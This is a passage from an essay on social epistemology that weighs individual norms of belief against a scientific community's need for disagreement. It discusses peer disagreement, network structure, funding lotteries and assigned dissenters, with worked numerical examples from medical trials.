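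Yet the doctor does not need to share her colleague's standards if she knows what they are. When a colleague who started at 0.8 reports 0.9, the doctor can work out that the evidence favours B by 2.25 to 1 and move to 0.69. Some permissivists therefore say that people should defer only to those who share their standards. Greco and Hedden reply that calling someone "rational" would then no longer identify them as worth trusting. Dogramaci and Horowitz add that keeping track of different standards takes extra effort. These replies show that shared standards are convenient, but not that every other standard is irrational.

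### Shared standards and the need for variety

If people uphold norms of belief because those norms help the community to find the truth, then good individual conduct should usually be good for the group. The social account therefore counts against the claim that divergence is common, but not against the claim that it is possible, since Dogramaci and Horowitz say only that the practice serves people's goals on the whole and allow that it can frustrate them in unusual cases.

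Research may supply more ordinary cases. Kitcher's chemists all abandoned phlogiston together because they responded in the same way to the same evidence, as surrogates do. Kuhn's scientists divided their work because they weighed accuracy and scope differently, and uniqueness implies that at most one of the resulting opinions was fully rational. Greco and Hedden suggest that where such values conflict, a rational person might hold a range of credences at once, one for each acceptable weighting. But if Kuhn's scientists all held the same range, their opinions would no longer lead them to different theories.

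Dogramaci and Horowitz can answer that shared rules of belief do not require everyone to do the same work. The surrogates in their account collect different evidence, and they can do so because they trust one another. This answer covers most cases in which a community needs people to investigate different things.

Dogramaci and Horowitz's argument is less convincing when the shared rules are faulty. If five people each judge correctly 80% of the time, a majority of them is right 94% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when the mistakes all come from the same faulty rule. Dogramaci and Horowitz assume that people can know their rules to be reliable, as anyone who is not a sceptic must to some extent. But a rule that is right 80% of the time is also reliable, and in a community of perfect surrogates nobody has different habits of judgement that might expose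 its errors in the other 20% of cases.

Even if evidence points in only one direction, competent people may read it slightly differently without any of them being irrational. *Could've Thought Otherwise* compares weighing evidence to polling voters. The electorate has one true state of opinion, but when voters are evenly split, two equally competent polls of 1,000 people will differ by more than two percentage points over a third of the time.

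If evidence permits a range of opinions, a community can have some of the disagreement it needs without anyone breaking a norm. Suppose the doctors' evidence permits any credence in B between 0.4 and 0.6. Those at 0.6 will keep using B, and the others will learn of their results. The benefit to the group does not justify their belief, and does not need to, because their evidence already allows it. How much disagreement a community can have in this way depends heavily on the size of the range, and *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* objects that permissivists cannot explain when evidence leaves people such freedom, or how much.

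### When equally informed people disagree

Individual and group epistemic goals conflict directly when epistemic peers, people about equally likely to be right about a question, disagree. Dellsén and Baghramian, in *Disagreement in Science*, ask how researchers with similar training and the same data can disagree, and whether their disagreement shows that one of them is less of an expert. Philosophers have mostly asked what each peer should do on discovering the disagreement.

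Suppose Ruth and Omar have read the same studies. Ruth's credence that a new treatment is better than the old one is 0.7, and Omar's is 0.2. The Equal Weight View says that each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, so suppose they both move to 0.45. A common measure of a credence's inaccuracy is the square of its distance from the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.

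| | Ruth before | Omar before | Average before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The new treatment is better** | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.365 | 0.3025 |
| **The new treatment is worse** | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.265 | 0.2025 |

The compromise lowers their average inaccuracy by 0.0625 whichever treatment is better. But if they always use the treatment they think better, neither will now test the new one, whereas Ruth would have continued to test it without the compromise. They may therefore miss the evidence that would have shown which treatment is better.

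Other views of disagreement do not reliably avoid this. Thomas Kelly's early "right reasons" view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, holds that a person who has judged the evidence correctly should not change their opinion at all. On Kelly's later Total Evidence View and Jennifer Lackey's similar position, how far to change it depends on everything the person knows, including the disagreement. If Ruth read the studies correctly, she may stay at or near 0.7 and keep testing. But if Omar did, Ruth should come down to about 0.2. On the right reasons view, if evidence supports only one opinion, two peers who both obey the norm will agree, so their useful disagreement lasts only while one of them is mistaken. None of these views takes account of what the community needs.

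Some philosophers do take account of it. They cite the experiments in which people who argued for their own side reasoned well as a group, and conclude that the benefits of this division of labour can give a person an epistemic reason to stay confident when a peer disagrees. This is more plausible than the case for Firth's scientist, because the belief that improves is the one under discussion. Berker himself observes that deliberation takes time and that people who deliberate want to have the right answer by the end, not immediately. But this gives Ruth a reason to keep arguing, which she can do with a credence of 0.45. The benefit depends on what she believes only if people argue badly without full confidence, and in that case she is in Nora's position.

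Ruth can also report her first judgement along with her revised one, like the urn players who announce their ball as well as their guess. Her colleagues then learn that a competent reader found the studies encouraging. *How to Solve the Puzzle of Peer Disagreement* (Palmira 2019) recommends that peers try to find out more about how well placed each of them is to answer the question. It also tries to reconcile the importance of disagreement with the view that peers may continue to disagree. For Ruth and Omar, following the recommendation could mean checking which of them has misread a study before they settle on a figure.

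In *Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?*, Dang argues that collaborators do not need to share their reasons for a joint conclusion, and that a team can be justified in asserting it if the disagreement about reasons is itself justified. Suppose one geologist believes, on the basis of fossils, that the continents have moved and distrusts the magnetic measurements, while her co-author trusts the measurements and distrusts the fossils. If the fossil evidence is discredited, their conclusion still has support, which it would lack if they had agreed to rely on fossils alone. Neither of them has to believe anything against her evidence. The argument applies only once a team agrees on the conclusion, so it does not show what Ruth and Omar should think about the treatment.

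Scientists who disagree about the conclusion can also work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents. They found such projects hard to start and finish, but thought that collaborating improved the research and often saved time in peer review. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it consists of participants' opinions of their own completed work.

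### Whether norms of belief should change

Consequentialists who count everyone's beliefs and all later effects have the best case for changing norms of belief. They should favour a little dogmatism wherever it would bring a community more truth than the alternatives. But they must also count its effect on testimony. If scientists followed a norm of overrating their favourite theories, a colleague who heard a credence of 0.8 could not tell how much of it came from evidence rather than loyalty. The community would gain variety but lose some of its ability to learn from what its members say.

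If, as the social account holds, people criticise one another's beliefs because the practice is useful, they have a reason to change it when another practice would be more useful. Since the existing norms make testimony valuable, the natural place to start is with criticism that doesn't make testimony more valuable. For example, doctors could stop treating a colleague as a fool for running one more trial of B, but still object if she exaggerated the results.

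Evidentialists, and consequentialists who ignore a belief's later effects, hold that no benefit to the group gives anyone a reason to change norms of belief. They can still support any reform of funding, publishing or voting that works. Permissivists can add that people may keep different opinions within the range that the evidence allows. This helps Nora only if her evidence permits belief as well as disbelief.

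Some helpful errors, such as Melania's on the jury, could not become a norm on any of these views. To follow a rule like "make the mistakes that offset your colleagues' mistakes", she would have to know when her colleagues were wrong, and then she could tell them instead.

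## Ways for a community to keep rival options alive

Doctors who stop treating a colleague as a fool for running one more trial of B change how their community investigates without changing what anyone should believe. *The mix matters* suggests that such changes can be enough. Its simulated scientists moved towards one another's opinions when they disagreed, as Ruth and Omar did, but this harmed inquiry only when they concentrated on the hypotheses they thought most likely to be true. A community can therefore keep its norms of belief and change its members, their roles, their rewards or the links between them.

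### What the remedies have in common

Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many of these changes work in the same way. They reviewed models from philosophy, biology and the study of organisations, and concluded that any mechanism that prolongs transient diversity will improve the solution a group finally agrees on. Some mechanisms widen the search by giving members different starting points or methods. Others slow the spread of information, for example through sparse links, infrequent meetings or a reluctance to adopt other people's ideas. Copying errors can also help. In one simulation, people who miscopied part of a colleague's solution kept their own version of that part. Groups found better solutions as these errors became more common, up to 50%, the highest rate tested.

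All these mechanisms slow agreement, and they are worth using only when a problem is too hard for people to solve alone. Smaldino and colleagues also assume that members share the same goals and can tell which of two solutions is better. The benefits of different mechanisms don't simply add up, as Zollman found when he combined sparse links with great stubbornness.

The word "any" makes the principle too strong as practical advice. In *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*, groups whose members differed in skill were slower on simple problems, and the effect of these differences varied on complex ones. The principle concerns the variety of solutions a group considers, not the variety of its members, so this finding does not refute it. But an organisation that wants a variety of solutions can usually only choose a variety of people, who may not produce them.

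Experiments with people give mixed results too. Smaldino and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of teams in which only diversity in members' jobs within the organisation consistently predicted better performance. In another study, people who could all see one another's work kept searching in different places, because they noticed what their neighbours were doing and avoided repeating it. Cutting the links between such people would slow them down, and it is not needed to keep their searches varied.

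### What a delay costs patients

Suppose Treatment A cures 50% of patients, and Treatment B is equally likely to cure 60% or 40%. Doctors use the two equally often until a fixed number of patients have received B. If B has cured more than half of them, all the doctors adopt it. Otherwise, they all adopt A. The last two columns show how many fewer cures the doctors can expect than if they had all used the better treatment from the start.

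| Patients given B before the doctors agree | They choose the better treatment | Cures lost among 1,000 patients | Cures lost among 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 25 | 247 |
| 51 | 93% | 12 | 78 |
| 101 | 98% | 12 | 31 |
| 201 | 99.8% | 20 | 22 |

With 101 patients on each treatment, one group gets the worse treatment, so about ten fewer people are cured. If there are 1,000 patients in all, the 2% chance of choosing wrongly for the other 798 means about another two fewer cures on average. Waiting for 201 patients on B would make a wrong choice very unlikely, but 100 more people would have received the worse treatment. With 10,000 patients, the longer wait is worthwhile because many more people benefit from the right choice. A community should therefore delay agreement longer when a disease is common than when it is rare or a new drug will soon replace both treatments.

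The community can do better still by using the results to decide how long to wait. If the doctors stop as soon as B has ten more cures than failures, or ten more failures than cures, they choose the better treatment 98% of the time. On average they give B to 48 patients before choosing, and they lose about six cures among 1,000 patients instead of twelve. Sparse links and stubbornness are cruder remedies because they can keep a disagreement going long after the evidence would have settled it.

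The delay also raises an ethical problem. Under a principle called equipoise, physicians should enrol patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better. Once B has three more cures than failures, a doctor who began undecided is already 77% confident that B is better, though the trial may be far from finished. Wu and O'Connor, who compared ways of promoting transient diversity in 2023, suggest that when doctors disagree, funders can support each one in testing the treatment she prefers. They accept that if hardly anyone prefers a treatment, it may be wrong to test it as much as the community would need to in order to find the truth.

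Prolonged disagreement also does harm outside the profession. *How the structure of scientific communities could affect the public uptake* cites evidence that people are slightly less inclined to believe scientific findings when they think scientists disagree. Companies can exploit this. The tobacco industry, for example, paid for research on asbestos to raise doubts about whether smoke was a main cause of lung disease.

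### Fewer links and its alternatives

Zollman's simulations made sparse communication the best-known way to preserve diversity. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo 2025) compares it with four others, which concern the size of the community, the strength of its members' initial opinions, adaptive methods of learning, and weak ties (links between people in otherwise separate circles). Jonard and colleagues conclude that gains in accuracy often use a lot of resources. For example, a larger community is harder to mislead because it runs more trials at a time, but the extra trials use more resources.

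Having fewer links can greatly delay agreement. In simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, rings of 100 people were 0.88 percentage points more accurate than complete networks but took almost 2,000 rounds to agree instead of 20. Suppose the methods are medical treatments and each round covers 100,000 patients. If a tenth of the ring's patients get the worse treatment during the extra rounds, the ring must treat people for about 22,000 rounds, or 2.2 billion patients, before its greater accuracy makes up for the delay. The harm may be smaller, because the count of rounds continues until everyone is almost certain, and most doctors may have changed treatments long before then. But even if only 1% of patients get the worse treatment during the extra rounds, the ring must treat more than 200 million patients to make up for the delay.

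A community can also restrict communication between groups but not within them. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) suggest that semi-isolated groups could ease the conflict between preserving variety and spreading good solutions. Suppose fifteen doctors each give Treatment B to two patients, and stop using it if it cures fewer than half of the patients they know about. They can either pool all thirty results or split into three groups of five and share results only within each group.

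| | All fifteen pool their results | Three separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| **B cures 60%, and everyone drops it** | 10% | 0.5% |
| **B cures 40%, and somebody keeps using it** | 18% | 75% |

Three separate groups almost never all drop a good treatment after one round, since all three would have to be unlucky. But at least one group often keeps a bad treatment, because only one has to be lucky. Occasional contact reduces both problems, because a group with good results can persuade the others to return to B, and a group that was merely lucky can learn from the others' failures.

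Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment that supports this idea. Bernstein and colleagues put people into groups of three and controlled how often they saw one another's solutions. Someone in the group found the best solution in 33.3% of trials when members always saw the others' work, and in 44.1% when they never did. Groups whose members saw one another's solutions only every third round found the best solution about as often as groups without contact, and their average solution was about as good as in groups with constant contact.

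Scientists sometimes work separately on purpose. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project worked in isolation to produce images of the same black hole and compared them only at the end. Wu and O'Connor approve of this, but point out that its purpose differs from that of Zollman's ring. The teams kept their methods independent so that agreement between the images would count as evidence, whereas the ring keeps a rival theory from disappearing.

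### Which remedies are worth adopting

Wu and O'Connor ask whether each mechanism would prolong useful disagreement, whether it is feasible and ethical, and whether its benefits would outweigh its harms. They also ask whether a community should try to get rid of mechanisms that are already common, such as bias and prejudice.

| Remedy | Practical difficulty | Other costs | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
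| Fund some unpopular or exploratory research | Funders may not coordinate, and laboratories cannot easily change topic | The researchers take more risks with their careers | For |
| Recruit a wider range of people and promote overlooked work | Recruits may still struggle to get a hearing | Few | For |
| Require companies to share their results | Companies may do less research | Few, if companies can keep results private for a time or patent them | For |
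| Limit communication between scientists | Scientists want to share their work and have many ways to do it | Slower learning and a risk of lasting division | Against, except for temporary separation |
| Encourage stubbornness or confirmation bias | These traits are hard to change | Lasting division and less public trust | Against |
| Leave prejudice against some researchers in place | None, since it already exists | It wrongs people and can deny them credit | Against |

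The case for recruiting a wider range of people is weaker than the table suggests, at least as a way to prolong transient diversity. Wu and O'Connor draw on a simulation by Fazelpour and Steel in which two groups learned better because they moderately distrusted each other, but Wu and O'Connor do not want anyone to encourage distrust. Their better argument is that people with different backgrounds may think of different hypotheses. The meta-analysis of teams gives this argument little support, since it found that gender and racial diversity typically made no difference to performance or lowered it, except when a team had little time. But a research field isn't a team with a single task, and fairness is a reason to give people a hearing whether or not it speeds up discovery.

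Requiring companies to share results could even shorten the time a community spends exploring different options. In a simulation by Wu, a small group that read everyone's results but kept its own private tended to reach the truth more often. The others received less evidence, so they explored for longer, and the secretive group learned from their work. If the group had to publish immediately, everyone would have more evidence but might settle sooner. A rule that lets companies delay publication could preserve some of the exploration and still make the results public.

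### Central funds or free choice

Funding is the most promising of these remedies because it can keep a laboratory working on an unpopular theory without slowing the spread of results. Wu and O'Connor propose that funders give most of their money to the most promising work and reserve smaller amounts for the rest. Funders could reserve more when the right answer matters greatly and less when a field needs a reasonable answer quickly. Long-term grants would help where research requires special equipment, since a laboratory that closes after a few bad years may be hard to replace.

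Public funders control only part of research, however, and in the United States businesses pay for 72% of research and development. Experts also disagree about which work is promising, and reviewers tend to prefer familiar and safe proposals. One answer is a lottery among the applications that pass a basic standard. If each of ten grants has a 70% chance of going to the favoured approach and a 30% chance of going to its rival, the rival gets nothing only about 3% of the time. Reviewers who simply ranked the approaches might give all ten grants to the favourite. Reserving three grants for the rival would guarantee it funding, but the funder would have to recognise in advance that it was worth protecting.

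The alternative is to let scientists choose for themselves. *Universities as Anarchic Knowledge Institutions* (2023) argues, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, that the loose organisation of research universities is not a weakness, because researchers who organise their own work maintain a diversity of approaches. This is a good reason not to run a university like a company. But scientists who choose freely may still all choose the same theory, as Kitcher's chemists did.

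A central funder could correct such a rush, but its mistakes would affect the entire field. If one funder wrongly rejects a good idea 40% of the time, five funders who judge independently will all reject it only about 1% of the time. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders could coordinate so that some support what others neglect. This works if they tell one another what they have decided to fund, but if they also adopt one another's opinions of what is promising, they lose the protection of independent judgement. The best arrangement may be for scientists to propose their own projects to several funders, each of which sets aside some money for approaches the others have turned down.

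### Unpopular work and who does it

A community can also assign somebody to defend a neglected view, as when a committee appoints a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the others favour. Nobody has to change their beliefs, and members can take turns. Smaldino and colleagues describe a simulated election in which students who each knew different things about the candidates mostly discussed what others had already mentioned. An appointed dissenter could counter this habit by asking for information nobody had mentioned yet.

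Colleagues may take an assigned devil's advocate's objections less seriously because they know she had to make them, and she may stop once she has done the minimum. An afternoon in the role is unlikely to produce the lasting commitment that Fleisher calls endorsement. The role works better for a committee that needs to hear objections than for a field that needs years of experiments.

Years of unpromising work may also be bad for the person who does it. In the earlier example, where programme A needed ten people and programme B a great many, the best split put 14 scientists on A and 86 on B. With one prize for each successful programme, each scientist on A would have about a 5.7% chance of winning, compared with about 0.4% for each scientist on B. Established scientists can refuse unpromising work more easily than junior researchers who need a job, so the people with the least power are likely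 to do it.

People who already lack influence may also do useful work that others ignore. Wu simulated a dominant group that ignored a marginalised group's results, while the marginalised group learned from everybody. The marginalised group found the truth more often, because the dominant group accepted less evidence and so explored for longer. In a real field, though, people the majority ignores may get little credit for being right. In interviews at a mostly white American university, academics of colour reported that colleagues devalued their topics and methods.

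Wu and O'Connor recommend compensating scientists who take on exploratory work. Money alone may not be enough if promotion depends on discoveries. A university that asks someone to spend five years on an unlikely theory could guarantee her position for that time and judge her on the quality of her experiments. Otherwise she has good reason to refuse, or to switch to a safer topic before anyone knows whether the theory works.
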